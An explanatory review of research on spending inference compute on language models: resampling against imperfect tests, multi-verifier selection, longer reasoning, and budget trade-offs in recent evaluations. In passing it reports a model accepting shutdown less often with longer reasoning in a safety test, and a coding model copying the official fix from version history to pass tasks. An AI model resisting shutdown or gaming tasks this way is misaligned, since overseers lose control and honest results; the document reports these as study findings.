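*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; earlier titled "Inference Scaling fLaws") examines what happens when a verifier accepts some wrong answers. It used two benchmarks of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, whose original tests miss many mistakes. Those tests served as the verifier, and much more thorough test suites that other researchers had written for the same tasks showed which programs were really correct. In one task, a function had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests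 because they contained only whole numbers.

Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the thorough ones. For many of these models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so they could not have matched GPT-4o by resampling, even with unlimited compute. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write more fragile programs. That may be true, but the filter formula predicts much of the pattern without it. If every model's wrong programs passed the tests at the same rate, a model with a lower *p* would still have a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed.

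In a further experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave each accepted program a value of 1 if it was correct and a penalty if it was wrong, with no penalty for the attempts themselves. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

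Their simple model of the process, with rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, shows why the best limit on attempts is so low. It divides the tasks into 58% easy ones, where Llama is right on 87% of attempts, and 42% hard ones, where it is right on 13%. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. The first attempt yields an accepted right program on 56% of tasks and an accepted wrong one on 11%. By the third attempt, most of the remaining tasks are hard, so that attempt yields an accepted right program on 2.8% of all tasks and an accepted wrong one on 3.9%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, stopping after two attempts is best.

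With no limit on attempts, accuracy in this model rises from 56% and levels off at 72%, while a perfect verifier would raise it to 100%. A weak test suite therefore recovers a bit more than a third of the available gain. Accuracy does not fall with more attempts, as it can with best-of-n, because resampling stops at the first accepted answer instead of continuing in search of a higher score. Further attempts can be harmful only if wrong answers carry a penalty.

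The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. Its height depends on the verifier, and the original HumanEval and MBPP tests are weak verifiers. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with especially weak tests caused much of the effect. They also found that the best number of attempts was much higher for some models than for others, especially when mistakes carried little penalty, and they could not explain the difference.

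### How much a better verifier recovers

By the same formula, resampling in the Llama example would reach 89% if the tests accepted 5% of wrong programs instead of 25%, and 97% if they accepted only 1%. These figures assume that the better tests still accept every correct program and catch mistakes equally well on easy and hard tasks.

Combining several imperfect verifiers can have a similar effect. If two checks have independent errors and passing each one multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 20, passing both multiplies the odds by 400. At *p* = 1%, an answer that passes both would be right about 80% of the time, compared with 17% with one check. Running the same check again adds nothing if it makes the same mistake each time.

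Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver on this principle. It uses up to 33 reward models and *judges*, which are language models prompted to assess an answer. Weaver discards the least useful verifiers, turns the scores of the rest into accept-or-reject votes, and gives more weight to votes from the more reliable verifiers.

The difficulty is finding out which verifiers are reliable without the right answers. When the researchers learned the weights from labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy was about 20% lower on average than with labels for all of it. Weaver instead estimates reliability mainly from how often the verifiers agree. If two verifiers err independently, the share of answers that both accept is

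*p* × *t*₁ × *t*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁ × *f*₂.

The system can count this share directly, and a few labelled questions are enough for a rough estimate of *p*. Each pair of verifiers gives one such equation, and each verifier gives another from its overall acceptance rate. Three verifiers therefore give six equations for six unknown rates, which is enough to find them if the verifiers do better than chance. Weaver looks for the rates that best fit all the equations. It then applies the filter formula once for each verifier's verdict and returns the answer most likely to be right.

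With the same 100 answers per question as in the earlier table, Weaver averaged 87.7%, against 68.4% for the first answer and 91.9% for coverage. Its improvement over the first answer was about 82% of the available gain. On GPQA Diamond it reached 72.1%, compared with 49.7% for the leading reward model. Weaver's overall average was slightly above the 86.7% that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored with one attempt.

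This result is strong evidence against the idea that selection must stop improving early, although some of the ability came from the other models that checked the answers, several of them as large as the model that wrote them. Weaver also beat voting with smaller models, scoring 70.0% compared with 57.2% when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and no verifier was larger. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, which makes selection easier than among open-ended answers.

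Weaver did worse on AIMO 2024, a set of difficult competition problems where very few of the attempts were right. The filter formula predicts this, since a low *p* requires a much larger *t*/*f*. Adding verifiers also brought diminishing gains, because they tended to make the same mistakes on hard questions, contrary to the assumption of independent errors. Checking 100 answers with the full set of large models takes a lot of compute. A model with about 400 million weights, trained to imitate Weaver's scores, kept about 98% of the accuracy with a small fraction of the compute for checking.

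For some tasks, running a program or checking a proof can replace a learned judgement. A thorough test suite makes *f* small, but Stroebl and colleagues note that users rarely have human-written tests for a new task. Model-written tests may accept wrong programs and reject correct ones.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean come closest to a perfect verifier. If *f* is zero, every accepted answer is right, and selection keeps all of the coverage, including the slow power-law gains from thousands of attempts. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so a valid proof can answer the wrong question if someone mistranslates the original into Lean. Much of mathematics and most everyday questions also have no formal version to check.

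## Is compute better spent on longer attempts, more attempts or a larger model?

Separate attempts don't build on each other, so if one gets most of the way through a proof and then goes wrong, the next starts from the beginning. A longer attempt can keep the part that worked and repair the rest. A developer can also use the compute to train a larger model, which should need fewer attempts. The best option depends mostly on how hard the problem is for the model and how much use the model will get.

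### What a longer attempt can do

Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. A whole attempt is right only 0.12% of the time (0.8^30), so finding one that works takes about 800 attempts on average. Now suppose the model can recognise a wrong step as soon as it writes it, and can try each step up to three times. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which happens 0.8% of the time, so the whole attempt succeeds 79% of the time (0.992^30). The retries add at most 24% to the compute. Without them, it would take more than 1,200 separate attempts to have a 79% chance of getting at least one right.

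The example favours longer attempts because it assumes that the model detects every wrong step and that checking takes no compute. A model that never detects its errors gains nothing from the chance to correct them. Tools can expose some of the errors a model would miss. A coding system can run a test suite partway through an attempt and use the error message to fix the program, while a separate attempt would have to discover the same error again.

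A wrong assumption early in a long attempt can spoil the rest, because everything the model has written becomes part of the input for what it writes next. Separate attempts each start fresh, and they can run at the same time. The *context window*, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, also limits the length of a single attempt.

### Making a model keep working

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a simple way to control the length of an attempt. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The resulting model, s1-32B, writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends it, then its answer. To shorten an attempt, the software inserts the marker early. To lengthen one, it blocks the marker and adds "Wait", which can lead the model to recheck its work. In one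 example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and answered three.

*Budget forcing* can make a model reason for longer by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and adding "Wait". On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with 30 questions, s1-32B scored 50% without it and 57% with it. The gain had levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

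On a test of 30 questions, that gain is two more right answers. Scores on larger tests also improved only slightly, from 92.6% to 93.0% on the 500 questions of MATH500 and from 56.6% to 59.6% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. The added word seems to matter as well. When the software lengthened attempts by blocking the marker twice and added nothing, the MATH500 score fell from 93.0% to 90.2%, whereas with "Wait" it stayed at 93.0%.

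Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that longer attempts scale better than separate ones, but their main comparison does not isolate the effect of length. It compared s1-32B using budget forcing with a majority vote over up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model, which lacked the extra training. When they tried parallel methods on s1-32B itself, a tree search over 16 parallel attempts, guided by a reward model that scored each step, did better than both plain voting and longer attempts. However, the token counts left out the reward model's own compute. When the prompt allowed long attempts of up to 512 steps, the response exceeded the context window on 12 of the 30 questions, and accuracy dropped sharply.

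### Long reasoning on other kinds of task

Researchers have tested long reasoning mainly on mathematics. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a March 2025 Microsoft study by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, compared nine models on a broader set of eight tasks that included scheduling, navigation and spatial puzzles. Five of the models were *reasoning models*, trained to write long reasoning before answering, and four were conventional models. The researchers ran every model five times, so they could compare one long attempt with the coverage of five shorter ones.

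The reasoning models brought gains on every task, but the gains varied widely. In the 3SAT task, a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions at once. GPT-4o, a conventional model, solved 13% of these puzzles with one attempt, and its coverage with five attempts was 35%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini averaged 96% with a single attempt. A long attempt should help with this sort of problem, because the model can try some values, run into a contradiction and go back. The two models also had different training, so length may not account for the whole difference.

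On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o answered 48% of questions correctly with one attempt. At least one of five attempts was correct on 74% of questions, close to o3-mini's 78%. This is weak evidence that five short attempts and a perfect selector can nearly match long reasoning, because the questions have four options and five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time.

Models that used more tokens were not reliably more accurate. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three percentage points of each other, but R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Balachandran and colleagues also found that a model's unusually long answer was sometimes a sign that it was struggling. The benefit of long reasoning shrank as problems got harder.

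All the models improved when they could retry with feedback, but the feedback came from a source that had the correct answer and commented on each wrong attempt without revealing it. Most users can't provide that kind of help, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to what users should expect.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Muennighoff and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from s1-32B until one fit within a chosen length limit, and accuracy fell as the limit increased. They suspect that short answers are mostly those where the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. If so, the mistakes cause the extra length, and cutting long attempts short would not correct them.

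Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In their "natural" set-up, each model answered every question five times, and the researchers ranked the five answers by length. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but an attempt that starts badly can still be both long and wrong. In the "controlled" set-up, they used the prompt or a setting to request more or less reasoning. Reasoning length matched these requests only loosely, but a fall in accuracy here is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused it.

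The simplest task was counting. A question might say that you have an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and ask how many fruits you have. The answer was always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time. When the researchers asked for more reasoning, its accuracy fell to around 85–90% with the mathematical distractors and around 80% with the code. OpenAI's o3 held steady with the mathematical distractors and improved with the code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell most, from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest when there were five mathematical distractors. That fall did not appear in the controlled set-up, so bad starts may explain much of it.

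In a variant, the questions looked like famous paradoxes. One included the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, but the task was to count the rooms. Claude Opus 4 and R1 did worse with more reasoning, often because they recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant sentences raised accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because it made the paradox harder to recognise.

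The second kind of task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study correlated best with grades (0.73). As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Other models gave mixed results, and Qwen3-32B improved. The problem largely disappeared when the prompt included eight or sixteen students with their grades.

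In the third, the model had to solve logic puzzles by using clues to match people with their attributes. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose with moderate reasoning, fell with more, and then recovered. o3's accuracy showed no clear trend except on the largest puzzles, where more reasoning helped, and these were also the only puzzles without distracting clues. In the natural set-up, Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1 were all less accurate in their longer answers than in their shorter ones. In the longest answers, the models tended to test every possible arrangement and revisit sound deductions. The 16,000-token limit on reasoning does not explain the lower accuracy, since the largest puzzles needed only about 6,400 tokens.

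Gema and colleagues also asked the models questions about being switched off, which have no correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being switched off in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with the most. The figure for o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and R1's hardly changed. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend, so the drop seems specific to Claude Sonnet 4. Still, a model may behave differently with long reasoning than it did in a safety test with short reasoning.

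These experiments show that more reasoning can do harm, but they don't measure how often it does, because the researchers built the tasks to provoke failures. Accuracy stayed high on ordinary arithmetic tests such as GSM8K. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer training may have fixed these faults.

The best follow-up so far is *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which repeated the length-ranking test on four other benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on a test of social bias and a set of hard reasoning puzzles, but more accurate on tests of combining facts from several documents and of handling retail customer service. When the researchers added misleading material to the prompts, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model tested. This supports the idea that distraction is an important part of the problem, but the paper used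 the natural set-up, so its results can't separate the effect of extra reasoning from the effect of a bad start.

### Dividing the budget

A coding agent should benefit from long attempts more than most systems, because it gets new information every time it runs a command, but even for a coding agent the benefit runs out. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion weights, to fix bugs in real software. In each turn of an attempt, the model runs a command or edits a file and then sees the result. Raising the limit on turns helped until somewhere between 100 and 140, and after that it helped more to use the compute for separate attempts. With 16 attempts per bug and a trained verifier to choose between them, the smaller model's score on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.2% to 49.6%, and the larger model's from 52.6% to 58.8%.

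The plateau may be partly due to the models' training examples, which came from a larger model limited to 100 turns and so contained no productive work beyond that point. Models trained on longer attempts might plateau later.

Tools can also make a long attempt look more valuable than it is. While collecting the training examples, Tao and colleagues found that the larger model sometimes looked up the official fix in the software's version history instead of working it out. They removed the relevant history to prevent this.

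In an older study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how to divide a compute budget. They tested PaLM 2-S\*, a Google model, on 500 questions from MATH. They estimated the model's success rate on each question from 2,048 attempts, then sorted the questions into five groups from easiest to hardest for that model. These groups predicted the value of extra compute better than MATH's own difficulty labels did.

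The researchers first trained the model to revise its answers. Each training example showed up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They favoured wrong answers that resembled the right one, so that the model would learn to correct a mistake instead of starting again. Accuracy rose gradually with each revision, even beyond the four in the training examples. But the model changed about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, because its training had included only wrong answers to revise. The last answer in a chain of revisions was therefore not always the best, so a verifier or a vote had to pick from the whole chain.

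With this selection step, a chain of revisions was slightly more accurate than the same number of separate attempts. At a budget of 128 answers, accuracy on easy questions was highest with one long chain. On hard questions, it was highest when the model started several chains and revised each of them. Snell and colleagues explain that revision improves an approach that is already roughly right, while separate attempts are more likely to include a different approach.

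They also tested search guided by a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. *Beam search* writes several possible next steps, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and continues from those. It beat best-of-n with small budgets but often did worse with large ones. On the two easiest groups of questions, more search lowered accuracy. Some high-scoring solutions repeated steps that added nothing, and others stopped after one or two steps. Both look like over-optimisation of the score, as with the overrated answers in best-of-n. Beam search did better than best-of-n on the third and fourth groups, but no method made much progress on the hardest group.

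A search that simulated a few steps ahead before scoring each option generally did worse than the simpler methods at the same compute budget. The simulations used up compute, and the stronger search was also more likely to choose options that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

Snell and colleagues could roughly match best-of-n with a quarter of the attempts, for example 64 instead of 256, by choosing the method to suit each question's difficulty. That saving doesn't count the compute they used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question, far more than the 192 saved in that example. Estimating difficulty with little compute would make the saving real, and they suggest training a model to predict it directly.

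More recent work also found that no single method is always best. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared the main methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion weights, using four sets of reasoning problems and more than 30 billion generated tokens. The reasoning models fell into two types, which differed in how reasoning quality changed with the length of the reasoning and the difficulty of the problem. For each type, the best result achievable at each compute budget improved as the budget grew. When one method plateaus, switching to another may therefore still improve results.

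### A small model with more inference

A fair comparison between a small model and a large one gives both the same total compute. Snell and colleagues calculated this total from two standard approximations. Training a model with *N* weights on *D*_train tokens takes about 6*ND*_train arithmetic operations, and generating *D*_inference tokens takes about 2*ND*_inference. *D*_inference counts all the tokens the model will generate over its working life.

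A model with *M* times as many weights, trained on the same data and generating the same number of tokens, costs *M* times as much in total:

*M* × (6*ND*_train + 2*ND*_inference).

If the small model generates *k* times as many tokens as the large one, its total cost is

6*ND*_train + 2*N* × *k* × *D*_inference.

Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives

*k* = *M* + 3 × (*D*_train / *D*_inference) × (*M* − 1).

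The first term reflects that each token from the small model takes 1/*M* as much compute. The second is the compute saved on training, spread over all the tokens the model will generate. For a model 14 times larger, *k* is 53 when there are as many inference tokens as training tokens. With ten times as many inference tokens as training tokens, *k* falls to about 18, and it never drops below 14 however heavily people use the model.

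Snell and colleagues used this formula to compare PaLM 2-S\* with a model about 14 times larger that gave one answer per question. They tried 0.16, 0.79 and 22 inference tokens per training token. By the formula, the small model could generate about 258, 63 and 16 times as many tokens as the large one in these cases.

The small model did better on easy questions, and often on intermediate ones when use was light or moderate. The large model usually did better on the two hardest groups or when use was heavy. These results fit the paper's title, which continues *can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, but they don't show that test-time compute is always more effective.

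Snell and colleagues point out that generating answers for self-training often uses far fewer tokens than the model's original training, so it counts as light use. The formula then gives the small model a large budget for each problem, which favours searching with that model over training a bigger one, provided that the small model can solve the problems at all.

The comparison probably favours the small model. The researchers sorted questions by difficulty using the correct answers, which nobody has in normal use. The formula also leaves out the verifier's compute. If a verifier of the same size as the small model reads every answer, it roughly doubles the compute per answer, so *k* falls by half, from 53 to about 26 when the token counts are equal. The researchers also enlarged the model without giving it more training data. Dividing the same training compute between size and data might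 have produced a stronger large model.

Later results are more dramatic. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion weights, given enough test-time compute, beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, and that a 7-billion-weight model beat o1 and DeepSeek R1 on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The first result is less surprising given that, even ignoring training compute, the small model can generate about 405 tokens with the compute the large model needs for one. The small model also used a process reward model, and the best way to use the compute depended heavily on which reward model was used. Both benchmarks test mathematics, where reward models have had plenty of training data, so the results may not extend to tasks that are harder to score.

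### Why the exchange rate does not stay fixed

Researchers have looked in several settings for a single rate at which inference compute replaces training compute. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied the trade-off for programs that play the board game Hex with tree search, and *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compared it across a number of fields. Snell and colleagues point out that much of the 2023 survey's analysis of language models covered settings where the correct answer was known. A rate measured in those settings describes coverage, so it assumes perfect selection.

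Even with perfect selection, the rate changes from problem to problem. Suppose a large model solves a certain kind of problem on 60% of single attempts, and a model 14 times smaller gets several attempts of the same length, with a perfect verifier that uses no compute. The coverage formula gives the number of attempts the small model needs to reach 60%. The equal-compute formula then gives the heaviest use at which the small model can make that many attempts without using more total compute than the large model.

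| Small model's success rate per attempt | Attempts needed to reach 60% | Small model is cheaper as long as the large one would generate |
|---:|---:|---|
| 20% | 5 | any number of tokens |
| 5% | 18 | fewer than about 10 times its training tokens |
| 1% | 92 | fewer than about half its training tokens |
| 0.1% | 916 | fewer than about 4% of its training tokens |

The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern that Snell and colleagues found. The small model is the better choice on easy problems, however many questions it will answer. On hard problems, it is better only when it will answer few questions. If its success rate is zero, no amount of inference can replace the larger model's training.

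Extra attempts solve a benchmark's easy problems first, so the benchmark's overall exchange rate gets worse as the budget grows. A rate measured between 1 and 50 attempts will overstate the benefit of going from 50 to 2,500.

When selection is imperfect, more attempts can fail to make up for a weaker model. For example, some weaker models could not match GPT-4o by resampling against weak tests. A better verifier would change how many attempts a weaker model needs to match a stronger one, even if both models stayed the same.

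The rate also depends on whether the models have already been trained. A developer who has yet to train either model can count the whole saving on training, but for a user choosing between two finished models, that compute is already spent. For the user, *k* equals *M*, so the smaller model has to match the larger one with 14 times as many tokens instead of 53.

The larger model can also use extra test-time compute. Snell and colleagues gave it one answer per question, which is a sensible baseline for measuring what inference can replace. A developer with a large budget would more likely give the large model several attempts at the problems it finds hard. If both models get more attempts, the small one has to match a score that is also rising. The small model may solve a problem once in a thousand attempts when the large model solves it once in ten, and a modest number of extra attempts at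 such a problem helps the large model far more.

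## How much do the strongest models gain from very large budgets?

The strongest models can now work on a single task for hours or days, using millions or even billions of tokens. The most systematic evidence on how much this helps comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models. Its paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how the scores of 12 models changed as their token budgets grew.

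### The AISI experiment

The main experiment tested three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six attempted the same five benchmarks. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and Humanity's Last Exam contains difficult questions from many academic fields. TerminalBench tests command-line work, and SWE-Bench Pro tests changes to real software. HealthBench tests medical advice, which another model grades against criteria written by doctors. The researchers also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, from an overlapping set of models.

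The cap on each attempt was between 5 and 30 million tokens on the five main benchmarks, 50 million on a set of 71 short security challenges, and 100 million on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps to complete. Tokens the agent reads count towards the cap, so an agent that reads 100,000 tokens of its own history at each of 100 steps uses 10 million tokens, even if it writes very little.

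Long attempts outgrow the context window, so whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier steps with a summary written by the model. The model could also submit an answer, keep working and submit another, up to 999 times. After each submission, the software prompted it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. The software ended the attempt if another model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent.

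Each model made ten attempts at every task on the main benchmarks. In five attempts, it received oracle feedback, a truthful message about whether each submission was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. These attempts ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other five, the software only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared success at each benchmark's usual budget with success at their own budget cap. Where published tests use a range of budgets, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the highest budget in that range. The last column of the table shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

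| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Average gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 |
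| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | less than 0.1 |

The ± figures appear to show the spread between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread is nearly as large as the average, so the average is a poor guide to what any one model would gain. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so 11.7 points is less than a task and a half. Those tasks were public, and the researchers warn that newer models may have seen some of them in training.

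TerminalBench looks unresponsive in the fifth column only because its cap was barely above the largest usual budget. It gained more than Humanity's Last Exam each time the budget doubled. According to *More compute, more capability*, AISI's blog post about this research, raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens increased performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, so most of the benefit came within the range that some published tests already allow. HealthBench, by contrast, stayed flat even with more than 600 times the usual budget. The researchers could not tell whether the models lacked the medical knowledge, the grader could not recognise better answers, or the software suited the task badly.

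They also checked which curves were still rising at the cap, counting a curve as flat if its slope over the last doubling was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the security challenges and three of five on The Last Ones. On HealthBench, all six curves were flat, and results on the other benchmarks were mixed.

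The threshold for "still rising" is low, since one point per tenfold increase is only 0.3 points over the last doubling. Each model made at most 120 attempts in total on FrontierMath, so one late success would add 0.8 points and put its curve above the threshold. The result for the security challenges is more convincing because it held for every model.

A flat curve can also come from the rule for ending attempts. When models received no feedback, at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended before the budget was used up because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. The models had run out of new answers under that prompt, but a fresh start or a different prompt might have produced more.

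### Which submission counts

On the benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, an attempt counted as a success if any submission in it was correct, even if the model had no feedback and later replaced that answer with a wrong one. The curves are therefore closer to coverage than to the accuracy a user without a verifier would get.

McFadyen and colleagues tested this by rescoring the attempts made without feedback, counting only the first or last submission. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. The researchers report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers, but this can only apply to last submissions, because their other results show the first submission scoring 12.7 points below the best one. They say their findings on longer and parallel attempts held under all three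 scoring rules, but give no figures. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

The next table shows how many percentage points the models gained over their first submission by resubmitting. The column without feedback also shows how many points a user would lose by always keeping the first answer.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback |
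|---|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, about 24% of first submissions were correct. Resubmission raised success to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. The effect of feedback was statistically clear on this benchmark and on SWE-Bench Pro, but not on the other three benchmarks.

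The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model with feedback could have solved by elimination. Models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the gain, which suggests they searched through many candidate answers, though lucky guesses may account for some of the gain. Grader errors can't explain the result, because in a check against two stronger models the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

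McFadyen and colleagues point out that such feedback is much less realistic for open-ended expert questions than for tasks that software can check. The largest gain, on Humanity's Last Exam, therefore came from feedback that users would rarely have.

Even with feedback, the models often got stuck. On Humanity's Last Exam, 46% of the attempts with feedback ended with at least three equivalent answers in a row, although the software had marked each one wrong.

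### One long attempt or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used the recorded attempts to compare one long attempt with ten attempts at a tenth of the budget each. The table shows average success at the full cap and, in the last column, the total budget at which ten attempts began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Ten do better from (tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
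| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |

A set of ten attempts counts as a success if any one succeeds, so the comparison assumes perfect selection both within and between attempts. Tasks that involve tools and files need a lot of work before an attempt can succeed, which explains why splitting the budget helps only at large budgets on three of the benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the average difference is equivalent to two successes among the 72 model-task combinations, too few to support a general conclusion.

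The large gain on HealthBench is doubtful for another reason. An answer succeeded if it scored above 0.38 on a scale that runs up to 1, but the differences between the grader's scores and those of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24. The researchers argue that errors in both directions cancel out over many submissions. That would be true of an average, but here one overrated answer in ten is enough for a success. Suppose an answer deserves 0.2 and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with that standard deviation. The answer would pass 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time if the errors were independent. Errors tend to cluster on the same questions, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still account for much of the gain.

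On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget across several attempts, partly because their single attempts already succeeded more often, which left less room for improvement. But on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten attempts than with one, which suggests they were making good use of the longer attempt.

### What newer models do with the compute

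A model can score higher at a large budget by solving harder tasks, solving the same tasks more often, or needing fewer tokens. To separate these, McFadyen and colleagues defined a model's *reach* as the share of tasks it solved in at least two attempts. On those tasks, they measured its *reliability* (how often it succeeded) and its *efficiency* (how many output tokens a success took).

Reach increased on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The newest model was more likely than the oldest to reach a task of average difficulty, by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the security challenges, 25 on TerminalBench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on all of these benchmarks except HealthBench.

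Efficiency improved on four benchmarks and showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The largest improvement was on the security challenges, where the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. When the researchers kept only the tasks that every model could reach, the improvement was somewhat smaller, with the newest model using about 40% as many tokens as the oldest. This restriction could have made the improvement larger instead, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens.

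If newer models differ from older ones mostly in that they can solve harder tasks, and those tasks take many tokens, a test with a low token cap will miss part of the difference. On the security challenges, FrontierMath, and TerminalBench, the newer models' curves also rose more steeply once the models had begun to succeed. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, which the averages hide.

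### Time horizons depend on the budget

A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds with a chosen probability, which AISI sets at 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. In AISI's security challenges, the horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. These figures come from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so 14 hours is an estimate of where success would fall to 80%, not a score on a set of 14-hour tasks.

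A cap has this effect because long tasks usually need more tokens and so reach it first. About 8% of the security tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. The Last Ones would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI had earlier estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that horizons on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper when each task gets 50 million tokens. An organisation that keeps its cap fixed to make results comparable over time will therefore understate how fast the most capable systems are improving, if users can afford the larger budget.

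The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed data on 228 software tasks and 26 models from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Difficulty for the models hardly increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If security tasks behave similarly, the rise from 2 to 14 hours is a bigger achievement than a rise from 2 to 14 minutes would be.

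### How quickly tokens grow with the length of a task

AISI reports that the number of tokens needed for a task follows a power law in the time a human takes to do it, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The estimate uses the fewest tokens any model needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 security tasks. It leaves out tasks that no model solved, including any that would have needed more tokens than the cap allowed.

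The exponent conflicts with AISI's own examples, in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. If tokens were proportional to human time raised to a power of at most 1, the hour-long task would need at most 60 times as many tokens as the one-minute task. In the examples it needs roughly 1,000 times as many, which implies an exponent of about 1.7.

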